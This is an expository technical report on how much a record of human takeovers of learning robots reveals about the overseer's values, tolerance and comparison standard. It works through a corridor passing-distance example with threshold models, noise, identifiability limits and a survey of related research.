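# What an Overseer's Takeovers Can and Cannot Reveal About Their Values

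## What a record of takeovers contains

Many machines that learn from data operate under supervision some of the time. An overseer, such as a safety driver in a self-driving test car or a technician with a robot arm's controller, lets the machine act and takes control when its behaviour seems bad enough. Engineers record these takeovers and train the machine on them, a practice that roboticists call interactive imitation learning, so the overseer doesn't have to demonstrate whole tasks or grade every movement. Each takeover reflects a judgment that an action was too poor to allow, so a long record of them should carry some information about what the overseer values and how much imperfection they will tolerate. How much information it carries depends on what the record includes and how the overseer decides.

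### From supervision to a log

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, separates human-gated supervision, where the person chooses when to take control, from robot-gated supervision, where a learned component triggers a request for help. In this report, "takeover" always means the human-gated kind, because its timing reflects the overseer's judgment.

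*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that lets an overseer take control of a household robot. The robot has two arms and a wheeled base and does jobs such as packing books into boxes. While the learned system drives it, a pair of motorised handles in front of the overseer copies the motion of the arms, so that the overseer's hands start in the right place. When sensors in the handles' grips detect a touch, the overseer takes control of the robot's arms, torso, base and grippers, steers it out of trouble and lets go. The learned system then makes a new plan from wherever the robot is. At every timestep, the log records the robot's observation of its surroundings, the action the learned system proposed, the command the robot executed, and a label for who was in control.

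The last two action entries agree while the system drives and usually differ during a takeover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, recommends keeping them apart because mixing them in a log attributes the overseer's skill to the system. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) represent each moment by an observation, a robot action, a human action and an indicator that equals 1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. The human action is empty whenever the indicator is 0. The log therefore records the overseer's own action only when they stepped in, and not what they would have done at the other moments, which are usually the great majority.

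A takeover comes after the behaviour that provoked it, so it can be hard to tell which actions were responsible. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a method that trains a robot to avoid takeovers, gives a score of −1 to the single step before the overseer steps in and 0 to every step without a takeover. Ai and colleagues put a separate label on the 15 frames before each takeover. Both choices are conventions, and a wrong one blames actions that did not provoke the takeover. The numerical examples below ignore this problem and pair each takeover with the one action that caused it.

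An emergency stop records less than a takeover does. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) describes it as a large red button that ends the run and sends the robot back to the beginning. The overseer never steers, so the log shows only that someone stopped the robot in a certain situation, not what it should have done instead. Ainsworth and colleagues think people find this signal more natural to give than advice about actions or values, and perhaps give it with less noise. A takeover includes the same yes-or-no decision and adds the overseer's own action. Most of what follows concerns the yes-or-no decision.

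### The threshold rule

To reason from the record back to the overseer, one needs an account of how the overseer decides. The usual account has three ingredients.

The first is value. Write Q(s,a) for how good the overseer judges action a in situation s to be, counting its later consequences. The symbol comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, where Q stands for the total reward to expect after taking a in s. Here it stands for the overseer's own judgment, which need not match any reward that an engineer has written down. Next comes a reference action, b, with which the overseer compares what the system does. It might be the best action available, or the one the overseer would have taken. The difference in value between the two is the shortfall:

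D(s,a) = Q(s,b) − Q(s,a).

Finally, the overseer has a tolerance, τ, the largest shortfall they accept without taking over. Under the threshold rule, they take over exactly when D(s,a) > τ.

The shortfall exceeds τ exactly when Q(s,a) < Q(s,b) − τ. The right-hand side does not depend on the system's action, so it acts as a bar, h(s) = Q(s,b) − τ, the lowest value the overseer accepts in situation s. The boundary is the dividing line between actions that trigger a takeover and actions that do not.

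Consider a robot that drives along a corridor and passes a person walking the other way. It can leave a gap of 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20 cm. Suppose the overseer compares every pass with the 100 cm one and has a tolerance of 3, and that their values are these:

| Passing distance | Value | Shortfall | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 0 | 0 | no |
| 80 cm | −1 | 1 | no |
| 60 cm | −2 | 2 | no |
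| 40 cm | −5 | 5 | yes |
| 20 cm | −9 | 9 | yes |

The bar is 0 − 3 = −3, and the boundary lies somewhere between 60 and 40 cm. The numbers are invented, but the setting is a real research topic. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* describes corridor experiments that vary the gap between a robot and a walking person. The researchers expected comfort to grow with distance but thought it unclear how to quantify that relationship. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites evidence that pedestrians also want more room from a faster robot. In the example, speed and all other conditions besides distance stay fixed.

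Current research relies on rules of just this form. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, whose experiments use a simulated overseer with an emergency stop, have that overseer step in when

Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s,a) > B.

Here π\*(s) is the best action in situation s, Q\* is value under the true goal of the task, and B is the tolerance, or permitted gap. The left-hand side is a shortfall with the best action as the reference action. They adapted the rule from Luo and colleagues, whose version uses whatever the simulated overseer would have done as the reference action and scores both actions with a separate value function. In that version, an overseer can judge driving well but drive badly, so the reference action may be far from the best one.

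### Noise, and how well the rule fits people

No person applies a threshold with perfect consistency. The simplest repair supposes that on each occasion the overseer perceives the shortfall with a random error: they react to D + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Call σ the noise scale; it has the same units as value. The overseer takes over when D + ε > τ, and the probability of this is

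P(takeover) = Φ((D − τ)/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. It rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The probability of a takeover is therefore 0.5 when the shortfall equals the tolerance. With a noise scale of 2, the corridor overseer takes over in about 7% of passes at 100 cm, 16% at 80, 31% at 60, 84% at 40 and 99.9% at 20. As σ shrinks towards zero, the rise in takeover probability around the tolerance steepens into a step, which is the threshold rule.

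Statisticians call this a probit model, and *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses the same function to model takeovers. Luo and colleagues add randomness more crudely, with a simulated overseer that takes over with a fixed probability, typically 0.95, when the gap is too large and 0.05 otherwise. Their overseer would take over equally often for a pass at 40 cm and one at 20 cm, whereas under the noisy threshold rule the frequency rises with the shortfall. The choice of rule therefore determines whether takeover frequencies carry any information about an action's value beyond which side of the boundary it fell on.

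People may not follow such a rule. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to the value of the best action was nearly identical at moments with and without a takeover. Recent progress distinguished these moments much better, as people tended to step in after the value of the robot's situation had stalled or dropped over a stretch of steps. The study is small, and its values came from trained reference systems, so a person with different values might have looked inconsistent when they were not. Still, it is direct evidence against a rule based on one action at a time. *Q-OIL* instead proposes that a takeover becomes likely when recent progress falls below a cutoff. This cutoff is also a threshold, so a record of takeovers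 would still show only which side of it the robot's behaviour fell on.

Overseers also differ in when they take over. In the experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot had run into obstacles. This may reflect a difference in tolerance, but a novice with the same tolerance as an expert would also step in earlier if they expected worse consequences from the same manoeuvre.

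### Moments without a takeover

Most entries in a log show an overseer doing nothing, and some training methods discard them. HG-DAgger, a widely used method, learns only from the actions the overseer performs while in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argued in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) that this wastes data, because an overseer who could have stepped in and did not has implicitly accepted the system's action as good enough.

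Their model assumes that the overseer considers some set of situation–action pairs good enough. While the robot stays within that set, the overseer leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves the set, they take over and bring it back. This divides each stretch of driving into three parts: the early part before a takeover counts as good enough, the last steps before it (the final 15, or about three metres, in the driving experiments) count as bad, and the overseer's own driving serves as a demonstration.

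Every group becomes a constraint on a score that the system learns. Spencer and colleagues write the score as a cost, so that high is bad, but in terms of value the constraints are

- no takeover: Q(s,a) ≥ h(s);
- takeover: Q(s,a) < h(s).

A third constraint is that the overseer's own action must be better than the alternatives in the situation where they used it. Spencer and colleagues use one threshold for all situations and set it to zero, noting that its exact value doesn't matter for their purpose. They say they want a system that settles for good enough, which can learn where the boundary is without learning the whole value function.

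One of their small examples shows why the times when the overseer does not take over matter. A robot chooses left or right at a junction. Turning left leads to a second junction, where the overseer always takes over and demonstrates a left turn, while turning right leads to no trouble. A robot that learns only from the demonstrations can turn left at both junctions and match every demonstration, yet the overseer will have to rescue it every time. The constraints on good and bad actions rule out that behaviour.

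The evidence from a real vehicle is more mixed. Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner, with a person as overseer. Their method needed 311 samples of the overseer's driving before the car stopped colliding, while HG-DAgger needed 223. But their method produced smoother steering, with a final score of 0.0135 on their measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. This fits the idea that long stretches without a takeover contain information about smooth driving that rescues lack, though the result comes from one corner and an overseer trained to be consistent.

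Learning from takeovers depends a good deal on the overseer's consistency. When Spencer and colleagues replaced the careful overseer with a simulated one that scored similar-looking situations very differently, the system's performance hit a ceiling. A reviewer of their 2020 conference version had raised the same concern about human overseers, adding that the good-enough region shifts during training because behaviour that passes early on may seem bad once the overseer expects more. Inattention is another concern, since the log entry is the same whether the overseer approves or is looking elsewhere.

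Suppose the overseer in the corridor is attentive, free of noise and perfectly steady, and the log covers each passing distance a thousand times. The overseer never takes over at 100, 80 or 60 cm and always takes over at 40 and 20 cm. Five values, a reference action and a tolerance produce this pattern. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Two overseers with different values are observationally equivalent if they would produce the same takeovers, and any quantity that differs between two such overseers is not identified. Which of the numbers in the example could someone recover from the takeovers alone?

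## Why the value scale and the tolerance cannot be told apart

Someone with the complete log could not recover the overseer's values or tolerance, even if they knew that the overseer compares every pass with the 100 cm one, which in practice they would also have to guess. They could recover the overseer's rough threshold for taking over and, from that, a partial ranking of the passes.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

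Under the threshold rule, an overseer's values, reference actions and tolerance determine when they take over. Two overseers are observationally equivalent if they would make the same takeover decision for every situation and action the log could ever contain, including those the robot has not tried yet. A quantity is identified if it is the same for all observationally equivalent overseers.

Statisticians usually define identifiability for a model's parameters, the numbers that specify it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) roughly defines a parameter as identifiable if different values of it never produce the same distribution of data. The paper also considers whether anything other than parameters can be identified. This broader notion is useful for takeovers because the log determines whether the overseer ranks the 60 cm pass above the 40 cm one, even though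 that ranking is not a parameter. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two observationally equivalent overseers who differ on it.

Some uncertainty about the corridor overseer comes from testing too few distances. The five original distances place the boundary somewhere between 60 and 40 cm. A thousand more passes at those distances would not narrow that range, because a noiseless overseer makes the same decision every time. A single pass at 50 cm would halve it, and five well-chosen passes would bring it below 1 cm. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as limiting the unknown reward to a set of candidates, so that only candidates in every set remain. A repeated pass gives the same set again, so only a pass at a new distance can rule out more candidates.

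An overseer with a tolerance of 3 and one with a tolerance of 30 can agree about every pass at every distance, so observing more passes would not tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by sorting all possible rewards into groups that would generate identical data. With unlimited data, a learning method can find the right group, but it cannot tell which reward in that group is the right one.

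### Scaling, shifting and stretching

Suppose we multiply all the overseer's values and the tolerance by the same positive number c. A shortfall is a difference between two values, so each shortfall D becomes cD, and cD > cτ exactly when D > τ. With c = 10, the corridor shortfalls become 0, 10, 20, 50 and 90, and the tolerance becomes 30. The overseer still takes over only at 40 and 20 cm.

Someone who minds close passes a lot but is very patient can therefore make the same takeovers as someone who minds them a little and is impatient. If the values were in euros, the original overseer would pay €5 to widen a pass from 40 cm to 100 cm and the scaled overseer would pay €50, but their takeovers would be the same. Luo and colleagues describe their tolerance as the overseer's confidence level, with a smaller tolerance making the overseer readier to step in over slight faults. That interpretation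 works for their simulated overseers because they control the value scale, but a human overseer's tolerance can't be interpreted this way until someone has fixed the scale.

Shifting changes the values and leaves the tolerance alone. Add a number g(s) to the value of every action in situation s, and possibly a different number in each situation. The shortfall becomes

[Q(s,b) + g(s)] − [Q(s,a) + g(s)] = D(s,a),

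so nothing happens to the takeovers. Adding 7 in the corridor gives values of 7, 6, 5, 2 and −2 and moves the bar from −3 to 4. An overseer who dreads having the robot in that corridor at all and one who is delighted to see it there will take over from the same passes, provided they agree about the differences between passes. Takeovers therefore leave open how good the overseer thinks one situation is compared with another.

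Stretching is the greatest obstacle to telling the value scale and the tolerance apart. Let f be any strictly increasing function with f(0) = 0. If we replace every shortfall D with f(D) and the tolerance τ with f(τ), the same shortfalls exceed the tolerance, because f(D) > f(τ) exactly when D > τ. Scaling is the special case f(x) = cx, but f can also stretch the scale very unevenly. For example, it can send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 to 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1 and 1000.

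| Passing distance | Original shortfall | Scaled | Stretched | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 80 cm | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | no |
| 60 cm | 2 | 20 | 2.9 | no |
| *Tolerance* | *3* | *30* | *3* | |
| 40 cm | 5 | 50 | 3.1 | yes |
| 20 cm | 9 | 90 | 1000 | yes |

The original and scaled overseers may hold the same opinions in different units, but the stretched overseer holds different opinions, which a choice between two robots would reveal. One robot passes at 100 cm 99 times in 100 and at 20 cm the other time, while the second always passes at 60 cm. For the original overseer, the average shortfall is 0.09 with the risky robot and 2 with the steady one, so they prefer the risky robot. For the stretched overseer, the averages are 10 and 2.9, so they prefer the steady one. Skalse and colleagues recall from classical decision theory that choices between gambles determine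 values up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. One person's choices between gambles therefore couldn't reveal the scaling either, but they would reveal how much risk the overseer would accept, which takeovers leave unknown because the values may be stretched.

Learning the tolerance from some other source would not be enough either, since the original and stretched overseers both have a tolerance of 3. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which concerns models that score a chatbot's answers. Their model gives each answer an average quality and a spread, and learns both from people's choices between pairs of answers. Adding a constant to every average leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number. They prove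 that labels recording whether an answer clears each of two known thresholds determine both the averages and the spreads. The proof relies on random variation in the judgments, without which the labels would only sort the answers into three bins.

### What the boundary does fix

In each situation, the takeovers divide the actions the robot has tried into accepted and rejected ones, with the bar between them, so the overseer ranks every accepted action there above every rejected one.

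The five corridor distances make ten pairs. The takeovers determine the order within six of them, because each of the three accepted passes ranks above each of the two rejected ones. They do not determine the order within the three pairs among 100, 80 and 60 cm, or within the pair of 40 and 20 cm. Of the 120 ways to rank five passes without ties, 12 fit the log.

From one situation, we can infer only that the overseer values the three accepted passes above the two rejected ones. An overseer with any values that fit this will take over at 40 and 20 cm, and at no other distance in the log, if the tolerance equals the value of the 100 cm pass minus a bar set between the two groups. Such an overseer could like 60 cm best and think 40 cm worse than 20 cm. Only common sense about personal space rules this out. The log doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps between values either. All three overseers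 in the table rank the 60 cm pass above the 40 cm one, but the difference in value is 3 for the original overseer, 30 for the scaled one and 0.2 for the stretched one.

A very strict overseer reveals which action is best, but not by how much. Pronovost and colleagues consider the extreme case of an overseer who steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, so only one way of behaving avoids takeovers. From that overseer's log, we could identify the best action in every situation but could not rank the others, and the second-best might be only slightly worse than the best or disastrous.

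Spencer and colleagues describe what their method learns as a level set of the value function, which fairly describes what takeovers can reveal. It is like a single contour line on a map with no heights marked, plus an arrow showing which side is uphill. They could set their threshold to zero because moving it only shifts the learned score by a constant. Econometricians call such a choice a normalization, a convention for picking one of several equivalent models, and Lewbel discusses it as closely related to identification. The convention causes problems only when someone compares the resulting numbers between overseers, because two people whose tolerances are both set to 1 may not be equally tolerant.

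Direct comparisons between behaviours would reveal more about an overseer's values than takeovers do, because a takeover decision compares each action only with the bar. Comparing every pair of behaviours without error would give a complete ranking, although Skalse and colleagues show that even this can leave the sizes of the gaps undetermined. Random error can help determine them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result that comparisons with one particular pattern of random error fix the total reward of each sequence of events up to an added constant.

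An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that good behaviour can coexist with the wrong values. A simulated robot had to cross a six-by-six grid, where the true reward favoured one route, and it learned only from simulated takeovers. It learned to make the best choices along the route from start to goal, but its learned values differed from the true ones. The experiment illustrates the problem but does not test it, because the method learns how well each move avoids takeovers and does not try to recover the overseer's values.

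Takeovers allow comparisons between situations only if the tolerance is constant. Suppose the corridor overseer also watches the robot pass people in a doorway, and takes over there at 60 cm, a distance they allow in the corridor. If their tolerance is the same in both places, the 60 cm pass must have a larger shortfall in the doorway. But the overseer may be stricter in doorways, perhaps because they would have less time to react. The shortfall could then be 2 in both places, with a tolerance of 3 in the corridor and 1 in the doorway. Even a constant tolerance allows comparisons only between shortfalls, because raising or lowering all the doorway values by the same amount doesn't affect any takeover.

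### Values that come from a reward

There is an objection to all this freedom. Values count later consequences, so the value of heading for the corridor ought to include what the overseer thinks of being there. If they dread it, they should take over when the robot turns towards it. In reinforcement learning, this link between situations takes the form of the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[max Q(s′,a′)].

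Here r(s,a) is the reward the overseer assigns to taking action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. E averages over what might happen next, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one. If values must obey this equation, changing them in one situation seems to require changing them in others.

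The trouble is that the reward is unknown too. Choose any bounded Q whatever, and define

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)].

Anyone who knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next situation, can compute the right-hand side. Substituting this r into the Bellman equation gives back Q. No other bounded function satisfies the equation for the same r, because the largest difference between two solutions would be at most γ times itself, and therefore zero. So Q is the value function for this reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses the same construction for continuous Q, as a step in proving that a tiny change in reward can switch the best action.

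Some overseers may judge an action assuming that the robot will carry on in its usual way, which need not be the best way. The same conclusion holds for them, because *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves that rewards and values correspond one to one for any fixed way of behaving. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also gives the inverse of this mapping, for bounded rewards and known dynamics.

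The dreaded corridor shows how the escape works. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that entering the corridor brings no reward. The five passes bring rewards of 0, −1, −2, −5 and −9, and nothing afterwards matters, so these are also their values. Entering is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. A second overseer values every pass 10 lower, at −10, −11, −12, −15 and −19. For them, entering would be worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and they might well take over at the entrance. But if they also attach a reward of 9 to entering, its value returns to 0, because their enjoyment of the robot's going in cancels their dread of being in the corridor. Their takeovers then match the first overseer's both at the entrance and inside.

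Researchers call this change potential-based shaping. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) covers the general case, in which φ is any function of the situation. Adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward shifts Q(s,a) down by φ(s) and leaves the choice of actions unchanged. In the example, φ is 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere.

It is reasonable to object that nobody's rewards look like that, but the objection relies on a belief about rewards that the takeovers do not support. It succeeds only if rewards are limited in some way. If the overseer cared only about delay and lost exactly 1 unit of reward per second, values would be in seconds and could not be rescaled. If rewards depended only on outcomes and never on the action that led to them, a robot that gambled between known outcomes would reveal some of the stretching.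 Other limits rule out less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues, for example, require every reward to lie between 0 and 1. This limits how large the scale can be but not how small, because halving all the rewards and the tolerance keeps the rewards in that range and leaves the takeovers unchanged.

If the reward can depend on what happens next, knowing the values exactly might not be enough to determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the values then determine only the reward's average over the possible next situations. Suppose half of all pedestrians startle when the robot passes at 60 cm. A reward of −4 when they startle and 0 when they don't gives this pass the same value as a reward of −2 every time.

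### Tolerance as a percentage

So far the tolerance has been a fixed amount of value, an additive tolerance. Several research designs use one. In *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the expert intervenes when their action beats the learner's by more than a threshold, and in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023), the teacher tolerates the student's action unless the teacher can do significantly better, by a margin ε. Luo and colleagues also state their rule this way, but report that a relative comparison was effective in practice. Their simulated overseer then tends to step in when

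αQ(s,b) > Q(s,a),

with α close to 1, such as 0.97. This is a proportional tolerance: the overseer accepts anything worth at least 97% of the reference action.

Because the tolerance is a percentage, multiplying every value by 10 multiplies both sides of the inequality by 10 and leaves α unchanged. Adding a constant, however, can change which passes the overseer accepts. Adding 100 to the original corridor values gives 100, 99, 98, 95 and 91. The bar is 97% of 100, or 97, and the overseer takes over at 40 and 20 cm as before. Adding another 100 raises the bar to 194, and the 40 cm pass becomes acceptable at 195. With the original values, the reference pass is worth 0, so the bar is also 0 and the overseer rejects everything except the 100 cm pass. If the reference pass were worth −100, the bar would be −97, and the overseer would take over even from the reference pass.

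A proportional rule therefore makes sense only if zero means something and values are positive. Tasks in which only reaching a goal counts meet both conditions. As Teegavarapu and colleagues explain, the best achievable value in such a task is proportional to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the goal after the action. The ratio between two values then depends only on the difference in steps. With γ = 0.99, an overseer who accepts 97% of the reference value accepts up to three extra steps, however far away the goal is. An additive tolerance allows more extra steps when the goal is farther away. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a tolerance of 0.02 allows two extra steps when the reference action leaves 10 steps to go, and 16 when it leaves 200.

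The takeovers don't determine the percentage either. Suppose we square the corridor values of 100, 99, 98, 95 and 91, which keeps their order because they are positive, and square α as well. The bar is now 94.09% of 10,000, or 9,409. The 60 cm pass, worth 9,604, is still above it and the 40 cm pass, worth 9,025, is still below, so the takeovers are the same, but the overseer now seems to tolerate a loss of almost 6% instead of 3%. This happens because taking logarithms turns the rule into log Q(s,b) − log Q(s,a) > −log α, which is an additive rule on the logarithms of the values, and squaring the values and α doubles both sides. In the goal-reaching task, squaring replaces γ with γ², and the permitted delay is still three steps. We can express the tolerance in steps there because assuming that only the goal matters has already fixed how values depend on the number of steps.

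It is doubtful that people judge in proportions. A proportional rule compares the value ratio with α, and that ratio did not distinguish takeovers from other moments in the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Their finding therefore counts most directly against this version of the threshold rule.

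## Why the action the overseer compares against stays hidden

So far the corridor overseer has compared every pass with the 100 cm one. A real log doesn't record which pass the overseer compares against, so anyone reading it would have to guess. Even if the overseer told us exactly how much they value each pass, removing all the uncertainty about scaling, shifting and stretching, their takeovers would still not reveal which action they compare against or how large their tolerance is.

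### Many comparisons, one bar

The reference action and the tolerance enter the threshold rule only through the bar, h(s) = Q(s,b) − τ. If we swap the reference action for one worth 1 less and also lower the tolerance by 1, the bar doesn't change. An overseer who compares with the 100 cm pass, worth 0, and has a tolerance of 3 has a bar of 0 − 3 = −3. One who compares with the 80 cm pass, worth −1, and has a tolerance of 2 has a bar of −1 − 2 = −3. Both take over from exactly the same passes, even though the first has a more demanding standard and forgives more.

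Random error in the overseer's judgment doesn't help identify the reference action. Under the noisy threshold rule, the probability of a takeover is Φ((Q(s,b) − τ − Q(s,a))/σ), where the reference action's value and the tolerance again appear only as a difference. With the same noise scale, both overseers take over equally often at every distance. A proportional tolerance has the same problem, since accepting 90% of a reference worth 100 sets the same threshold as requiring all of a reference worth 90.

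Knowing the values does narrow the possibilities. If the reference is a pass the robot could have made, and the tolerance isn't negative, the overseer must accept the reference action itself. It can then only be the 100, 80 or 60 cm pass, and with a bar of −3 the tolerance is at most 3. But an overseer need not compare with a pass at all. Suppose that stopping in the corridor, so that the person has to walk around the robot, is worth −3. Then all five of these overseers take over at 40 and 20 cm and nowhere else:

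| What the overseer compares with | Value of the reference | Tolerance | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible action (100 cm) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Their own likely action (80 cm) | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| What they expected the robot to do (60 cm) | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Stopping | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| A fixed standard | – | – | −3 |

### What a takeover means under each comparison

If the overseer compares the robot's action with the best possible one, as in the rules in *How To Guide Your Learner* and in Pronovost and colleagues' work, a takeover means the robot missed a much better option. If an even better option becomes available, for example because someone widens the corridor, the robot has to do better to avoid a takeover.

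An overseer may compare the robot's action with the one they would likely take, and take over when they think they would do noticeably better. The teacher in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* does this, and Korkmaz and Bıyık model an overseer who compares their own action with a prediction of the robot's. Such an overseer leaves alone any robot that drives as well as they do, even if both drive badly. A more skilled overseer should therefore step in over smaller faults. Yet one experienced operator in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* said they gave the robot time to explore, then stepped in because it was navigating inefficiently. This operator may have been very tolerant, or may have expected the robot to recover.

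An overseer who compares the robot's action with the behaviour they expected takes over when the action disappoints them. They could accept a 60 cm pass from a robot with a poor record and reject the same pass from one that usually leaves a metre.

An overseer who compares carrying on with stopping takes over when carrying on seems worse. Their takeovers don't show whether the robot could have done better, and they may let it pass at 60 cm when 100 cm was available. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a simple model of a robot that can let a person switch it off, gives switching off a value of 0, so a rational person switches the robot off exactly when its proposed action is worth less than 0. This convention is harmless within a single situation but not across situations, because stopping in front of a fire exit is worse than stopping in an empty corridor.

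Finally, an overseer with a fixed standard considers only the value of what the robot did, so they treat a robot that had no alternative the same as one that ignored several.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to turn human feedback into a comparison. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which is often unstated, and translate every option into something the robot might do. In their model, the person tends to choose options that lead to higher reward. If the robot has an off switch, the person can do nothing, which translates into the robot continuing as planned, or press the switch, which translates into the robot staying where it is for the remaining time. For punishment, Jeon and colleagues instead compare what the robot did with what the person expected it to do, because experiments suggest that people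 reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations.

For the off switch, their model gives

P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(stop) − r(continue)])),

where r is the total reward of a course of behaviour and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This is a noisy threshold rule with stopping as the reference action and a tolerance of zero. The only difference is that the random error follows a logistic distribution, which has a shape close to the normal one. With β = 1 and stopping worth −3, the corridor overseer stops the robot in 27% of passes at 60 cm and 88% at 40 cm.

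The model thus separates the reference action from the tolerance by assuming both. An overseer who values stopping at −2, but finds pressing the switch a nuisance worth 1, would press it just as often. Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set of options unstated is risky because we may get it wrong. They also point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over correcting it, so two options may be too few.

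A wrong guess about what the overseer is comparing against can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the robot has always passed people at 100 cm, and the overseer, who expects this and has a tolerance of 1, takes over when it passes at 60 cm. An engineer who assumes the overseer compared this pass with stopping will conclude that they would rather the robot stopped. In fact, they value the pass at −2 and stopping at −3. A robot trained on the engineer's conclusion might stop whenever it could not leave more room.

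Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated mistakes of this kind, using demonstrations rather than takeovers. In one simulation, a person showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava, considering only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what they wanted. When Freedman and colleagues generated the sets of options at random, the median loss was zero in every category of mistake, but rare cases led to large losses. The worst cases arose when the person lacked the best option, and the person's actual options and those the robot assumed each included some that the other lacked. Losses there could be ten times the largest in the neighbouring categories, and in the extreme case the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

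### A test in a narrow corridor

The five overseers in the table agree in the original corridor but not everywhere. Suppose the robot is in a narrower corridor where it can pass only at 40 or 20 cm, still worth −5 and −9, and it chooses 40 cm. An overseer who compares with the best available action, with a tolerance of 3, now has a bar of −5 − 3 = −8 and does not take over. An overseer with a fixed bar of −3 does, even though the robot chose the better of the two passes. Both would take over if the robot chose 20 cm, so that pass would not distinguish them.

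The other three overseers join one side or the other. The one who compares with their own action stays out if they would also pass at 40 cm, because their bar is then −5 − 2 = −7. The one who expected 60 cm takes over if they still expect it, but stays out if seeing the narrow corridor has lowered their expectation to 40 cm. The one who compares with stopping takes over if stopping is still worth −3, but stays out if a stationary robot would block the way and stopping is worth only −6. The test therefore separates standards that adapt to the circumstances from standards that do not, and each group may contain several kinds of comparison.

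Other changes would further distinguish these overseers. With a sluggish joystick, an overseer could manage only a 40 cm pass in the original corridor. One who compares the robot's action with their own would then have a bar of −7 and tolerate its 40 cm passes, while one who compares it with the best possible action would still take over. Changing the robot's record would show whether the overseer's expectations matter.

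The overseer's tolerance remains uncertain even if they stay out at 40 cm. When they compare with the best available action, a pass at 40 cm has zero shortfall, which any tolerance allows. A takeover at 20 cm would show only that the tolerance is below 4.

The test also assumes that each action has the same value in both corridors. People may expect less room in a narrow corridor, and if a 40 cm pass is worth −2 there, the overseer with the fixed bar will not take over either. Without a separate measurement of the values, there is no way to tell a relative standard from a fixed one. Subtracting h(s) from the value of every action in situation s makes the bar 0 in every situation and leaves the takeovers unchanged, so the takeovers of any overseer who follows the threshold rule are also consistent with a fixed standard.

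Even with known values, we need to consider what the overseer could do after taking over. If they could back the robot out of the corridor for a value of −1, that would replace the 40 cm pass as the best available action. An overseer who compares against the best available action would then have a bar of −4 and would take over as well. The test could also wrongly class a fixed standard as relative, because an overseer with a fixed standard may dislike the 40 cm pass but stay out when they can't do better.

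MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran a test with similar logic, using praise and punishment instead of takeovers. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. If participants had judged the dog by a fixed standard, they would all have given the first step of that round the same feedback. Instead, the average was 9.8 among those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog, and −10.8 among those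 who had seen the good dog.

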